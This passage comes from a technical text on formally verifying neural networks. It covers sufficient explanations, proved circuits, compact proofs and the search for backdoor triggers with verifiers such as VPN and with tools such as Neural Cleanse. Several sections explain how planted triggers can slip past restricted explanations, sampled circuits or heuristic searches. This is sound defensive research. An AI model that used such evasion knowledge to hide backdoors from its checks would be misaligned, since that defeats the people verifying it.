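The models were boosted trees, which solvers handle well. Marques-Silva (2026) writes in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* that neural networks were hard to explain formally in practice up to 2022, which may be why the early tests used trees. Bassan and colleagues tested Anchors and SIS, another sampling method, on neural networks and found that at most 25% of the explanations these methods produced were sufficient.

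The test is strict because one counterexample anywhere in the domain refutes an explanation. An Anchors rule is only meant to hold with high probability under the method's own sampling, and a refuted rule may still hold for nearly all sampled inputs. The refutation rates therefore do not measure how often the rules fail in use. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) replies that the definition of an anchor is stronger, requiring that changes to the other features "do not matter".

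Formal explainers, like verifiers, can have bugs. CRIL, the French laboratory behind the formal explainer PyXAI, hosts files that reproduce cases from a 2025 paper on bugs in that tool. One of the cases concerns how PyXAI breaks ties.

### Restricting the guarantee to realistic inputs

Many counterexamples are inputs that could never occur, such as a person recorded as both a husband and female in a census table. It seems unfair to reject an explanation because of them, or to enlarge one to exclude them. If R is the set of realistic inputs, the restricted definition requires that

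F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ in both D and R that agrees with x on S.

As with a smaller radius, the minimum explanation can shrink but never grow.

*Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) describes R with rules extracted from data and gives them to the solver as extra constraints. It applies this method to decision lists, boosted trees and binarised neural networks. The rules excluded some of the counterexamples to explanations from LIME, SHAP and Anchors, so more of these heuristic explanations passed. On most datasets some still failed, and the vast majority of those that passed contained unnecessary features.

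The restriction is risky when someone may have planted a backdoor, because an attacker can use inputs that the user's data would rule out as unrealistic. Suppose the rules for the example network include x3 ≤ 0.5, because every example in the user's data satisfies it. At (0,0,0), the minimal explanations over the full range are {x1, x3} and {x2, x3}. Under the rule they shrink to {x1} and {x2}, which omit the trigger x3, since holding x1 or x2 at 0 keeps the first hidden unit off.

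R is also hard to define for images, because no short list of rules separates photographs from noise. A second learned model could separate them, but the verifier would then have to analyse both models, and any error in the second would weaken the guarantee.

### Explanations that hold for most inputs

Probabilistic explanations keep the full set of inputs and tolerate some exceptions. For a threshold δ and a stated distribution over the altered inputs, a set S is sufficient with probability δ if

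P(F(x′) = F(x) | x′ agrees with x on S) ≥ δ.

Setting δ = 1 gives the ordinary guarantee when there are finitely many inputs and each has positive probability. A lower threshold can make explanations much shorter. In the four-feature classifier, 13 of the 16 inputs (81%) give output 0. With δ = 0.8, the empty set therefore counts as an explanation of the decision at (0,0,0,0), compared with three features at δ = 1.

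The same example shows that the deletion algorithm no longer guarantees a minimal set. Fixing x2 at 0 lowers the share of inputs with output 0 from 81% to 75%, so adding a feature can make a sufficient set insufficient. The algorithm would start with all four features and free x1. Freeing any one of the others would then leave a share of 75%, below the threshold, so the algorithm would stop at {x2, x3, x4} and never reach the empty set.

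Computing the probability exactly for a network requires measuring how much of the domain gives each output, whereas a verifier only has to find one counterexample or prove that none exists. Sampling is the practical alternative. If the output stays the same on 1,000 independent samples, then with 95% confidence it changes on fewer than about 0.3% of inputs. Anchors does something similar, so the main gain over it would be a clearly stated distribution and confidence level.

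A rare trigger can fit within this margin. If every pixel is black or white with equal probability, a particular nine-pixel pattern appears in one image out of 512. An explanation with δ = 0.99 could hold even if that pattern changed the output every time. An attacker deliberately chooses inputs that contain the trigger, so a low probability of failure on random inputs does not protect against the attack.

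### Whether people can use the explanations

Even a fully guaranteed explanation may be hard to read. FAME's traffic-sign explanations contain over 300 pixels. *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, a survey by Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, describes a trade-off between readability and generality. A list of fixed features is simple but covers few inputs, because it holds each feature at a single value. The survey also covers intervals and "space explanations", formulas that guarantee the class for every input that satisfies them.

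At (1,1,0) in the example network, the ordinary explanation is x1 = 1 and x2 = 1. An interval explanation is that both are at least 0.8, and a space explanation is x1 + x2 > 1.5. Unlike the other two, the space explanation shows that the features can compensate for each other. Kolárik and colleagues' tool extracts such formulas from the solver's proof that no counterexample exists. A formula with two features is easy to read, but one with hundreds of pixels would probably be harder to read than a list. They suggest plotting two or three features at a time, as they do with age and cholesterol in a model of heart-attack risk.

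Researchers have largely not tested whether formal explanations help people. The experiments described above measured correctness, size, overlap and running time, but not whether people who receive a formal explanation predict the model's behaviour better, or catch more of its mistakes, than people who receive SHAP scores. *Nothing Else Matters* did measure how well explanations predict a model's outputs, but with simulated users.

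Another complaint is that these explanations consist of pixels, while people think in terms of ears or wheels. The deletion algorithm can partly address this by treating a patch of pixels as one feature and freeing or fixing it as a whole. The guarantee still holds and the explanation has fewer parts, though it may cover more pixels. However, a verifier cannot establish that a patch is an ear. Some networks compute human-defined concepts in an intermediate layer, and explanations could refer to those, but only as far as the layer represents the concepts.

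The objection that sufficiency is not cause is partly right. A sufficient explanation supports causal claims about what the network would output if someone changed its inputs, but it doesn't establish which features the network used. At (1,1,1), {x1, x2} and {x3} each guarantee output A, and both hidden units contribute to the margin, so neither explanation alone describes how the network arrived at A. Describing that requires analysing the hidden units.

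## Proofs about a network's internal parts

A verifier already represents every hidden neuron as a variable, so it can prove statements about neurons as well as about inputs. The simplest of these are the rules that NASA's Prophecy technique infers from patterns of on and off neurons. If σ is such a pattern and c a class, the rule is

F(x) = c for every input x that produces σ.

This has the same form as a sufficient explanation but uses neurons instead of input features. It covers every input that produces the pattern, however far apart those inputs are.

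### Rules over neurons

*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method behind Prophecy and gave two ways to extract rules. One starts from a single input and records which neurons that input switches on. It then frees the neurons layer by layer, beginning with the last layer, until the verifier finds a counterexample. It restores the layer that led to the counterexample and tries to free that layer's neurons one at a time, much as the deletion algorithm frees features.

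A rule found this way fixes neurons in every layer up to some depth, and the inputs it covers form a convex region, which can be tiny. In a digit classifier with ten layers of ten neurons, one rule for the digit 9 fixed all 100 neurons and covered only one training image.

The other way learns rules for one layer from data and needs far fewer calls to the verifier:

1. Run the network on a large dataset, recording the on/off states in the chosen layer and the output.
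2. Train a decision tree to predict the output from those states. Each path through the tree is a candidate pattern.
3. Discard the paths that lead to more than one class, and rank the rest by how many inputs fit them.
4. Ask the verifier for an input that fits the pattern but gets a different class. If none exists, the rule is proved.
5. If one exists, add every neuron in the layer whose state is the same for all the inputs that fit, and ask again. If that fails too, fix the whole layer to the states produced by one input. Discard the rule if even this version fails.

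Suppose x3 stays below 0.5 in all the data available for the example network. In this data, the first hidden unit is off only for inputs of class B, so the tree gives the candidate rule "if the first unit is off, the output is B". The verifier refutes this rule with an input such as (0,0,1), which contains the trigger. The second unit is off throughout the data, so step 5 adds its off state to the pattern, and the verifier proves that the output is B when both units are off.

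Gopinath and colleagues studied a collision-avoidance network with six hidden layers of 50 neurons each. They found a pattern in the fifth layer that matched 109,417 of 384,221 inputs, and the network's output was "clear of conflict" for every matching input. The solver Reluplex proved a rule based on this pattern in five minutes, but only after they had tightened the pattern to fix 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. The tightened rule may cover fewer inputs, and it is not a very compact description of what the layer computes.

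It still helped in the two-step proofs described earlier, cutting the time for one safety property from 31 minutes to seven. For another property, which had timed out after 12 hours, no single pattern covered the whole input region, so the researchers divided the region into many parts and checked them in parallel. The longest check took two hours and ten minutes, though some of that gain comes from the extra processors.

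### What a proved rule covers

On/off patterns cannot express every useful rule. In the example network, every pattern with at least one unit on includes inputs of both classes, so no on/off rule guarantees A. A threshold rule can guarantee A, because the margin is positive whenever the first unit outputs more than 0.5. In *Prophecy*, Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) added threshold rules to the tool and connected it to the verifier Marabou.

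The new version checks a narrower claim than the rule itself. It limits every input feature, and every neuron in the layer, to the range of values found among the training inputs that fit the rule. The tool then sends Marabou one query per rival class. If any query fails or times out, the tool holds the layer at its values for a single training input and tries again, and in the last round it holds the input constant as well. The last round always succeeds because it covers only one input that already has the right output, so a user needs to know which round produced the proof.

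These ranges can hide a trigger, just as a restriction to realistic inputs can. In the example above, the first round would prove "first unit off, therefore B" because x3 never exceeds 0.5 in the data.

The tool's demonstration used a small convolutional digit classifier. Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds, but the rule applies to the final layer, whose ten neurons are apparently the class scores. It requires neuron 5 to exceed 2,202.6 and caps eight of the other nine below that value, so it nearly restates that 5 has the highest score. A rule for the digit 2, over an earlier layer of 32 neurons, is a better test. After 20 minutes, Marabou had ruled out six of the nine rival digits and timed out on the other three.

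Gopinath and colleagues also extracted rules from CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions, but did not try to prove them. One rule was meant to identify images of cars and trucks that CLIP classifies correctly. CLIP correctly classified every training image that fitted the rule, but only 67% of the test images that did. The published precision and recall imply that the test set had 100 correctly classified images and 49 misclassified ones, and that the rule fitted about 69% of each group. The rule therefore had no predictive value, although the researchers describe the rules as showing potential. Unproved rules of this type also serve as run-time monitors, including against backdoor triggers.

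### Why a circuit can fail between samples

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer the algorithm inside a trained network. Researchers often look for circuits, subsets of a network's components that supposedly produce a given behaviour. The components may be neurons, convolutional filters or the attention heads of a transformer. To test a circuit, researchers replace the outputs of all components outside it, which is called patching. The replacements may be zeros, averages over a dataset or values recorded on another input. The circuit passes the test if the network's output hardly changes on a sample of inputs.

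In the example network, patching the second hidden unit to zero leaves a circuit with only the first. This circuit is the simpler network that was indistinguishable from the full one on clean data. It passes on any sample with x3 below 0.5, although it leaves out the unit that responds to the trigger. When x3 exceeds 0.5, its margin is lower than the full network's by 2·(x3 − 0.5).

Real circuits can also fail much closer to the sampled inputs, because a small change to an input can switch on a neuron outside the circuit.

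### Circuits with proved agreement

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the sample with a verification query. Let f_G be the full network, f_C the circuit with the removed components patched, and Z a region of inputs, such as all images within a small radius of some test images. Their first guarantee, input robustness, requires that

|f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every z in Z,

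where δ is a chosen tolerance. Verifiers expect one network, so the researchers place the full network and the circuit side by side, feed both the same input, and treat the pair as a single network with two sets of outputs. The verifier then looks for an input in Z at which the outputs differ by more than δ. For the circuit above with δ = 0.1, it would find none as long as Z keeps x3 at or below 0.55.

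Input robustness assumes one fixed set of replacement values. Zero is the usual choice, although a neuron may never output zero in normal operation. The second guarantee, patching robustness, fixes a reference input x and varies the replacements instead:

|f_C(x, with replacements from z) − f_G(x)| ≤ δ for every z in Z.

Here the removed components take the values they would have if the full network received z. The query again uses two copies side by side, but the circuit receives x and the full network receives z. Connections carry the values of the removed components from the full network to the circuit.

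At (1,1,0) in the example network, if z can be any input, the replacement for the second unit ranges from 0 to 0.5. The circuit's margin then ranges from 0.5 to 1.5, while the network's margin is 0.5, so the guarantee fails for any δ below 1. One query can also combine the two guarantees by varying the circuit's input over Z and the replacements over a second region Z′.

### How small a proved circuit is

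The full network agrees with itself, so a circuit is informative only if it is small. The basic method is the deletion algorithm, which here tries removing one component at a time instead of one feature. For circuits, the result may not be minimal, because adding a component can break the circuit's agreement with the full network.

Hadad and colleagues show this with three hidden units, v1 = ReLU(x), v2 = ReLU(x) and v3 = x, and the output v1 − v2 + v3, which equals x for all x between 0 and 1. With zero patching, v3 alone is a perfect circuit, but adding v1 changes the output to 2x. An algorithm that starts with all three units cannot remove any single unit, so it returns the whole network.

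The researchers therefore distinguish four degrees of minimality, where n is the number of components:

| Guarantee | Meaning | Verification queries |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | at least one component cannot be removed by itself | about log n |
| Locally minimal | no component can be removed by itself | up to about n² |
| Minimal | no group of components can be removed | n, if adding components never spoils agreement |
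| Minimum | no other valid circuit has fewer components | exponential in the worst case |

They prove that adding components to the circuit never breaks agreement for the combined guarantee, given two conditions. Z′ must contain Z, and some input in Z′ must produce each combination of the values that components take on different inputs. An added component then takes a value that was already among the permitted replacements, so adding it can't produce a new output.

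Read literally, the second condition fails whenever one neuron feeds another. For example, if a neuron can output 0 or 1 and the next neuron copies it, each neuron can output either value, but the two can never output different values at the same time. The result would hold again if each removed component could vary independently within limits from bound propagation, but that test is stricter and would probably give larger circuits.

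Under the same conditions, the hitting-set theorem for explanations also holds for circuits. Blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal always breaks the agreement, take the place of contrastive explanations. Hadad and colleagues search for them by testing the removal of small groups in parallel. As with minimum explanations, the smallest set that hits every blocking set found so far gives a lower limit on the size of any valid circuit. If that set passes verification, it is a minimum circuit. In runs on 50 digit images, with groups of up to three neurons, some circuits from the one-at-a-time algorithm were exactly as small as this limit and the rest were larger.

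### What the circuit experiments found

The main experiments compared the one-at-a-time algorithm with and without proofs. Each circuit had to reproduce the network's behaviour on three test images, with zero patching. A classifier's circuit had to keep the correct class's score within δ of the original, and the taxiway network's circuit had to do the same for its numerical output. The version without proofs checked only the three images, while the version with proofs used the verifier α,β-CROWN to check all the inputs around them. The researchers then ran the verifier on the circuits found without proofs.

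| Network | Components | Sampled circuit: size, share verified | Proved circuit: size, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 31 neurons | 12.6, 19.2% | 15.8, 612 s |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9, 27.6% | 29.6, 991 s |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 72 filters | 16.5, 46.5% | 19.2, 2,971 s |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8, 9.5% | 6.8, 180 s |

Sampling took less than a third of a second per circuit. On every network, more than half of the sampled circuits failed verification, and adding between one and three components was enough, on average, to obtain a guarantee. All the proved circuits passed, because the algorithm accepts only removals that the verifier has proved safe.

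The failure rate depends heavily on the perturbation radius and the measure of agreement. In Hadad and colleagues' results, 62% of the sampled taxiing circuits held at a radius of 0.001, compared with 9.5% at 0.005, although they write that even infinitesimal perturbations break sampled circuits. When they required the digit circuits to keep the winning class ahead of the runner-up by half the original margin, 73% of the sampled circuits passed.

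Larger regions make proved circuits less informative. At a radius of 0.05, the average proved circuit for digits contained 28.8 of the network's 31 neurons. The sampled circuits were smaller, but every one failed somewhere within that radius.

In the patching experiments, between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or average replacements held over the full range of replacements. Proved circuits were about the same size as the others, except for digits, where they were smaller, at 17.0 neurons compared with 20.0 for zero patching. For the CIFAR-10 network, however, the proved circuits took 90 minutes each and kept 65.6 of the 72 filters, so they do little to narrow down which parts of that network matter.

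### Shorter proofs through understanding

A circuit guarantee compares part of a network with the whole. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead use an explanation of how a network works to prove how accurate it is over all its inputs. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers each have one layer and one attention head, and their average accuracy is 99.92%.

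The researchers found that the attention head gives larger numbers more weight, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies the numbers it attends to. A third path carries the last number directly to the output but contributes almost nothing.

Each proof establishes a lower bound b on a network's accuracy. It consists of a program that computes b from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any network of this design, b never exceeds the true accuracy. The argument is short, so the number of arithmetic operations the program performs serves as the length of the proof.

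The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ sequences, about 17 million, and requires no understanding of how the network works. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention averages over the numbers in a sequence. If the network is correct on certain simpler sequences, containing only the largest number, the last number and at most one other value, it is also correct on mixtures of them. The work for this proof grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, so the researchers call it cubic.

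Sub-cubic proofs also use the finding about attention weights. Because numbers well below the maximum receive little attention, these proofs can make a worst-case assumption about what the network copies from them instead of checking each one.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
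| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

The first use of structure gave by far the best trade-off between proof length and proved accuracy. It made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the proved accuracy by less than five percentage points. The next step shortened the proof by only a further factor of 16 and lowered the proved accuracy by 25 points.

The averaging step in the table reduces the precision lost by treating parts of the network separately. Suppose one part contributes −10y and another contributes 10y + z, where y and z are each 0 or 1. Their sum is z, so its minimum is 0. Minimising the parts separately gives −10 + 0 = −10, because the first minimum assumes y = 1 and the second assumes y = 0. The averaging step takes the second part's average over z, which is 10y + 0.5, subtracts it from the second part and adds it to the first. The parts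 become 0.5 and z − 0.5, and their separate minima add up to 0, the true minimum.

### Measuring understanding by proof length

Gross and colleagues measure how much a proof leaves unexplained by counting the free parameters, or unexplained dimensions, needed to describe the network's behaviour given the proof's assumptions about its structure. The brute-force proof makes no such assumptions, so it leaves one dimension for each of the 64 possible outputs on each of the 64⁴ sequences, or 2³⁰ in total. Across their 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. This correlation is partly built in, because proof length and the number of unexplained dimensions both grow with the number of cases a proof has to treat separately.

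Proofs tended to be stronger when the explanation they relied on was more accurate. Some sub-cubic proofs approximate the table of attention scores by a single trend, in which larger numbers get more attention. This trend fits some of the 151 transformers better than others, and proofs of the same kind established a higher accuracy for the transformers it fitted better. However, even for the proof strategy with the clearest relationship, the quality of the fit explained only 41% of the variation in proved accuracy.

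These results suggest grading explanations by both the tightness of the bound and the length of the proof. A false explanation gives a weak bound, because the proof has to assume the worst about everything the explanation gets wrong. An explanation that just restates the network gives a tight bound but a long proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a test of accuracy and simplicity that researchers can apply to any mechanistic explanation, whatever method produced it. It also cites follow-up work by Wilson Wu, Jaburi and others, part of which concerns networks that learn group operations, a family of algebraic tasks that includes clock arithmetic.

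The grade also depends on the proof writer's skill. The averaging step raised the proved accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% without changing the rounded length or the number of unexplained dimensions. A weak bound may therefore mean that the explanation is poor or that nobody has yet found the algebra to tighten the bound.

A more basic obstacle is noise. The attention scores come from multiplying several weight matrices, each containing small irregularities that no explanation covers. In practice these irregularities largely cancel, but a proof that approximates each matrix separately has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. The resulting error limit is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the bound on accuracy trivial. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors cancel, in which case better interpretability would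 not remove the problem. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with heuristic arguments about typical behaviour, which would give up the guarantee.

### The distance to present models

The transformers in these proofs have 8,320 parameters each and lack the feedforward layers and normalisation steps that are standard in language models. Commercial language models have billions of parameters and vocabularies of roughly 100,000 tokens. With a vocabulary that size, a cubic proof would need at least 10¹⁵ operations even for inputs four tokens long.

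Circuit discovery is also far from practical for large networks. The largest network in the experiments has 72 filters, and finding an input-robust circuit took about 41 seconds per filter. At that rate, a network with a million components would need about 16 months for a single circuit that describes its behaviour around three images. The real time would be much longer, because each query becomes harder as the network grows. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to work on larger networks as verifiers improve. Grouping neurons into larger components would reduce the number of queries, but each query would still involve two copies of the whole network.

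## Checking a trained network for a backdoor trigger

Formal explanations and circuit checks start from a known input or set of neurons, but a user who receives a network from an untrusted supplier does not know the attacker's trigger. To rule out a backdoor, the user has to consider every patch the attacker might have chosen and its effect on many inputs.

### What counts as a trigger

Let I be a set of features, such as the nine pixels of a 3 × 3 square, and let τ be a list of values for them. Write x[I ← τ] for the input x with the values τ stamped over the features in I. A network F has a perfect trigger of size s for the target class y if there are a set I of at most s features and values τ such that

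F(x[I ← τ]) = y for every input x.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies a version of the problem in which the patch location is known, and proves that even this version is probably harder in the worst case than an ordinary verification query. For fixed patch values τ, the condition for a trigger is the same as the condition for a sufficient explanation over the full input range, so a perfect trigger is a sufficient explanation of every input that contains it.

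In the example network, x3 = 1 is the familiar trigger for class A. Setting x1 = x2 = 1 also meets the definition of a trigger, because the first hidden unit then contributes 1 and the output is A whatever the value of x3. However, x1 and x2 may be the evidence that class A should depend on.

Only the size bound can separate triggers from genuine evidence. With s = 1, only x3 can force a class, but with s = 2, x1 = x2 = 1 also forces a class, and x1 = x3 = 0 forces B. Images have the same problem, since a patch large enough to hold a picture of a stop sign should change the output to "stop sign". The user must pick a size too small for any genuine evidence, and the proof then covers only triggers up to that size.

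Real triggers sometimes fail, so researchers usually require a trigger to work on a stated share θ of inputs, the attack success rate, instead of on every input. A lower θ detects weaker backdoors but also flags more features that are legitimate evidence. On uniformly random inputs, the example network outputs A 39% of the time. Setting x1 = 1 raises this to 69%, so with θ = 0.65, x1 = 1 alone would count as a trigger too.

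### VPN: starting from one image

VPN, the tool that Sun and colleagues built, finds triggers with an ordinary verifier. It takes a set T of correctly classified test images, a patch size, and a tolerance k, the number of images in T that a trigger may miss. An outer loop goes through the images and, for each one, through every patch location and every target class. For each combination, an inner loop does the following:

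1. Query the verifier: do any pixel values for the patch give this image the target class?
2. If none do, give up on this combination.
3. If the verifier returns values, stamp them on all the images in T. If at most k images miss the target class, report a trigger.
4. Otherwise, exclude those values and return to step 1.

If every combination fails for an image, VPN marks that image as impossible to poison. After k + 1 such images, it reports that the network is free of poisoning. This is correct as long as every search is exhaustive, because a trigger that fails on at most k images must work on at least one of any k + 1 images, and the search from that image would have found it.

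This argument fails in the published pseudocode when a search times out. The inner loop returns "invalid" both when the verifier proves that no suitable pixel values exist and when the search reaches its time limit. The outer loop treats both cases alike, so if every search timed out, the algorithm would still report that the network is free of poisoning. A separate return value for "unknown" would fix this.

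Timeouts are also likely, because step 4 excludes only one exact combination of pixel values. If a patch works on one image but not on the others, many nearly identical patches usually do the same, and the loop has to reject them one at a time. A 3 × 3 greyscale patch with 256 levels per pixel has about 5 × 10²¹ possible combinations. The flaw does not affect the published experiments, because they report only triggers that were found, not proofs that no trigger exists.

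### Transfer from small networks to larger ones

Sun and colleagues ran VPN with the verifier Marabou on two of their poisoned digit classifiers, fully connected (FC) networks with ten layers of 10 or 20 neurons. They used 16 test images, 3 × 3 patches and a limit of 1,800 seconds per search. They set k to 15, so VPN stopped at the first patch that worked on a single image. This requirement is much weaker than the definition of a trigger. The pseudocode, read literally, does not exclude an image's own class, so an image of a 7 that is still classified as a 7 after stamping would meet the requirement.

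The researchers then measured the patches' success rates, which are the evidence that the patches are real triggers. They also tried each patch on two convolutional networks (CNNs) that had been trained on poisoned digits and were too large to verify directly.

| Patch found in | FC, 10 per layer | FC, 20 per layer | CNN, 75,242 parameters | CNN, 746,138 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC, 10 per layer | 95.7% | 85.8% | 57.9% | 39.9% |
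| FC, 10 per layer | 96.7% | 94.0% | 74.5% | 68.6% |
| FC, 10 per layer | 96.7% | 93.7% | 64.4% | 80.1% |
| FC, 20 per layer | 97.3% | 94.7% | 70.2% | 81.1% |

For traffic signs, VPN used another verifier, nnenum, because Marabou could not handle the networks. Finding a patch for a network with 139,515 parameters took 5,108 seconds. The patch sent just over 30% of test images to the target class, "turn right", in that network, and 60% in a network with 494,251 parameters. It was much less effective than the attacker's trigger, a Firefox logo, which worked on every image in both networks.

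VPN also found a trigger in a fully connected digit classifier trained on clean data. The trigger sent 57.3% of images to class 2 in that network and 68.2% in the other clean fully connected network, but it did not transfer to the clean convolutional networks. These rates are in the same range as the transfer rates in the table, so a success rate of about 60% does not show that somebody planted the trigger. Failure to transfer between architectures might be a better sign that a trigger is accidental, though one example is weak evidence.

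Transfer helps to find triggers but not to prove their absence. A user can test a patch from the small network directly on the large one, and the result is valid however the patch was found. A proof that the small network has no trigger implies nothing about the large one without further argument, which Sun and colleagues leave to future work. Their approach also trains the small network on the same data as the large one. If an attacker edits the large network's weights directly, that data stays clean, so the small network would have no backdoor to find.

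### Constraints that many images share

VPN solves for one image and then hopes that the patch works on others. In *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, Pham and Sun (not the Sun who built VPN) solve for several images together. For each patch location, they write down one set of constraints per image:

- the patch pixels are variables between 0 and 1, and every other pixel keeps its value from the image;
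- every neuron stays within linear upper and lower bounds, which a bound-propagation method called DeepPoly computes;
- the target class has the highest score.

All K images share the same patch variables, so an optimiser can search for values that satisfy all the constraints at once. Suppose one image reaches the target class only when a patch pixel is below 0.3, and another only when that pixel is above 0.6. Each image has a successful patch, but the combined constraints have no solution, which proves that no single patch at this location sends both images to the target class.

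The bounds include every possible behaviour of the network, so "no solution" means that there is no trigger at that location. A solution may be an artefact of loose bounds, so the method then searches numerically for a real trigger and returns "unknown" for that location if it finds none.

The method can rule out a patch location using a single image. If the target class's highest possible score on that image is no greater than another class's lowest possible score, no patch at that location can work on the image. The method then skips the optimiser and the remaining images for that location. This saves work because a 3 × 3 patch fits in 676 places on a 28 × 28 image, and the method has to check all of them for each target class.

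Pham and Sun applied this check to 51 clean digit classifiers. Forty-five had three to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons. The other six were larger, including three convolutional networks and one with 1,024 neurons per layer. For each network and each of ten target classes, the task was to prove that no 3 × 3 patch makes the network assign all of the first 100 test images to that class, excluding images it misclassified or already assigned to that class. The method completed the proof for 455 of the 510 tasks (89%), including all those on the larger networks. On a 16-core machine, the small networks took between 14 seconds and nearly six hours each, and the larger ones took between six minutes and four hours.

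These proofs do not rule out a realistic backdoor. They show only that no patch works on every image in the set, so a trigger that fails on even one image is consistent with them. A trigger with a 99% success rate would work on all of 100 random images only about 37% of the time, so a network with such a backdoor could easily pass the check.

### From five images to a success rate

To cover imperfect triggers, Pham and Sun repeat the check on many small random sets. If a trigger succeeds on a share θ of images, it fools all K images in a random set with probability about θ^K. The probability that a set is free of any common trigger is therefore at most 1 − θ^K. For θ = 0.9 and K = 5 this threshold is

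1 − 0.9⁵ = 1 − 0.59 = 0.41.

If more than 41% of all five-image sets have no trigger that works on all five images, then no trigger has a success rate of 90% or more.

Each round of the test draws five images and runs the joint check. A round counts as safe if the check proves that no patch fools all five. After n rounds, of which z were safe, the test computes

L = (p₁/p₀)^z · ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))^(n−z),

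where p₀ = 0.42 and p₁ = 0.40 lie 0.01 above and below the threshold. L compares how well the two rates explain the results so far. With both error rates set at 1%, the test declares the network safe once L falls to 0.01/0.99 = 0.0101. Each safe round multiplies L by 0.952, so 95 safe rounds in a row are just enough.

Pham and Sun report exactly 95 rounds for target class 0 on a network with three layers of ten neurons. A round that is not safe multiplies L by 1.034, which cancels about 70% of the effect of a safe round. Class 2 needed 188 rounds, of which 133 were safe and 55 were not, according to the formula. The test therefore tolerates many failed proofs, as long as the share of safe rounds stays well above 41%.

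The table shows how many rounds and how much time more demanding checks need. The formula gives the number of rounds, and the times are averages per target class for a network with five layers of 50 ReLU units.

| Success rate θ | Images per set K | Threshold | Rounds if all are safe | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 0.41 | 95 | 5.7 hours |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.65 | 150 | 8.2 hours |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.67 | 155 | 9.2 hours |
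| 0.8 | 10 | 0.89 | 206 | 10 hours (the limit) |

Weaker triggers are much harder to exclude. For θ = 0.5 and K = 5, the threshold rises to 0.97, and it takes about 32 safe rounds to offset one unsafe round. Bound propagation on real networks returns "unknown" too often to meet this threshold. VPN found triggers of this strength in clean networks, and a network that passes at θ = 0.9 may still contain one.

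In the most favourable setting, θ = 0.9 and K = 5, the method cleared three of six small networks for all ten target classes and a fourth for nine. A network with five layers of 50 tanh units reached the ten-hour limit in every setting. So the useful claim, about triggers that work most of the time, covers networks with at most 250 hidden neurons, while the claim about 100 fixed images covers networks more than ten times larger. The first claim is also a statistical conclusion with a small chance of error, and only the result for each set of images is proved.

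### Triggers in clean and backdoored networks

At θ = 0.8, the same experiments found two triggers, for classes 2 and 5, in a clean network with three layers of ten tanh units. Together with VPN's results, they show that the size bound did not rule out unplanted triggers here, since even nine pixels were enough to force a class most of the time. A user who finds a trigger still has good reason to reject or retrain the network, because anyone who discovers the patch can use it, but the trigger alone does not show that the supplier is an attacker.

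Pham and Sun also trained 45 backdoored networks, stamping a white 3 × 3 square on 20% of the training images, and looked for the trigger with their numerical search. They recovered the exact square in all 33 networks where the backdoor worked, in 50 seconds on average. The attack had failed in the other 12, where either it worked on fewer than 80% of images or the network sent everything to the target class.

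This test was easier than a real inspection. Before the search, the researchers removed every image on which the planted square did not work, so they needed to know the trigger in advance. A user would have to run the search on unfiltered images, and there may be no patch that works on all of them.

### Neural Cleanse and other searches without proof

Most tools for finding triggers do not use a verifier. Neural Cleanse, from 2019, solves an optimisation problem for each class to find the smallest change that consistently makes the network assign inputs to that class. According to Sun and colleagues, it assumes that the attacker's target class needs a much smaller change than the others. In the example network, class A requires changing one feature and class B requires changing two, so A would be the suspect.

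This approach doesn't require the user to choose a patch size in advance, and it can analyse networks far too large for a verifier. A trigger it finds is as good as one from VPN, because the user can test either directly. If a verifier completes its search without finding a trigger, it has excluded every patch within the bound, whereas an optimiser that finds nothing may have searched the wrong region. In the example network, the second hidden unit is off when x3 is below 0.5, so the gradient gives no information about the trigger to a search that starts there.

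Attackers can also design backdoors to defeat the search. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) reports that Neural Cleanse and its extensions worked well at first on image classifiers with a single trigger, but struggle when a backdoor needs a combination of patterns. It also cites attacks built to evade this type of search. A more recent tool, DeBackdoor, needs only the network's outputs and a few clean samples, and tries many shapes, patches and blended patterns. Childress and colleagues describe its detection accuracy in experiments as near perfect, but those experiments used known attacks.

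*CBD* (2023) is a detector that offers more assurance than a heuristic but less than a verifier. It is guaranteed to raise an alarm if the attack meets certain conditions. If it raises no alarm, this rules out only attacks that meet those conditions.

### Universal adversarial perturbations

The triggers in clean networks are closely related to universal adversarial perturbations, first described in 2017. A universal perturbation is a single pattern δ that changes a network's output on most images when added to them. Usually δ may change each pixel by at most a small ε. An attacker can compute δ from the finished network without tampering with its training.

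A verifier can bound the damage by proving local robustness for each image separately, but this bound is too pessimistic because it allows a different perturbation for each image. For example, a classifier with one input z might output B when z is between 0.2 and 0.8, and A otherwise. If perturbations can be as large as ε = 0.15, neither 0.3 nor 0.7 is robust, because subtracting 0.15 changes the first output and adding 0.15 changes the second. But no single perturbation δ changes both outputs, because the margins for B are 0.1 + δ and 0.1 − δ, which sum to 0.2, so at least one is always positive.

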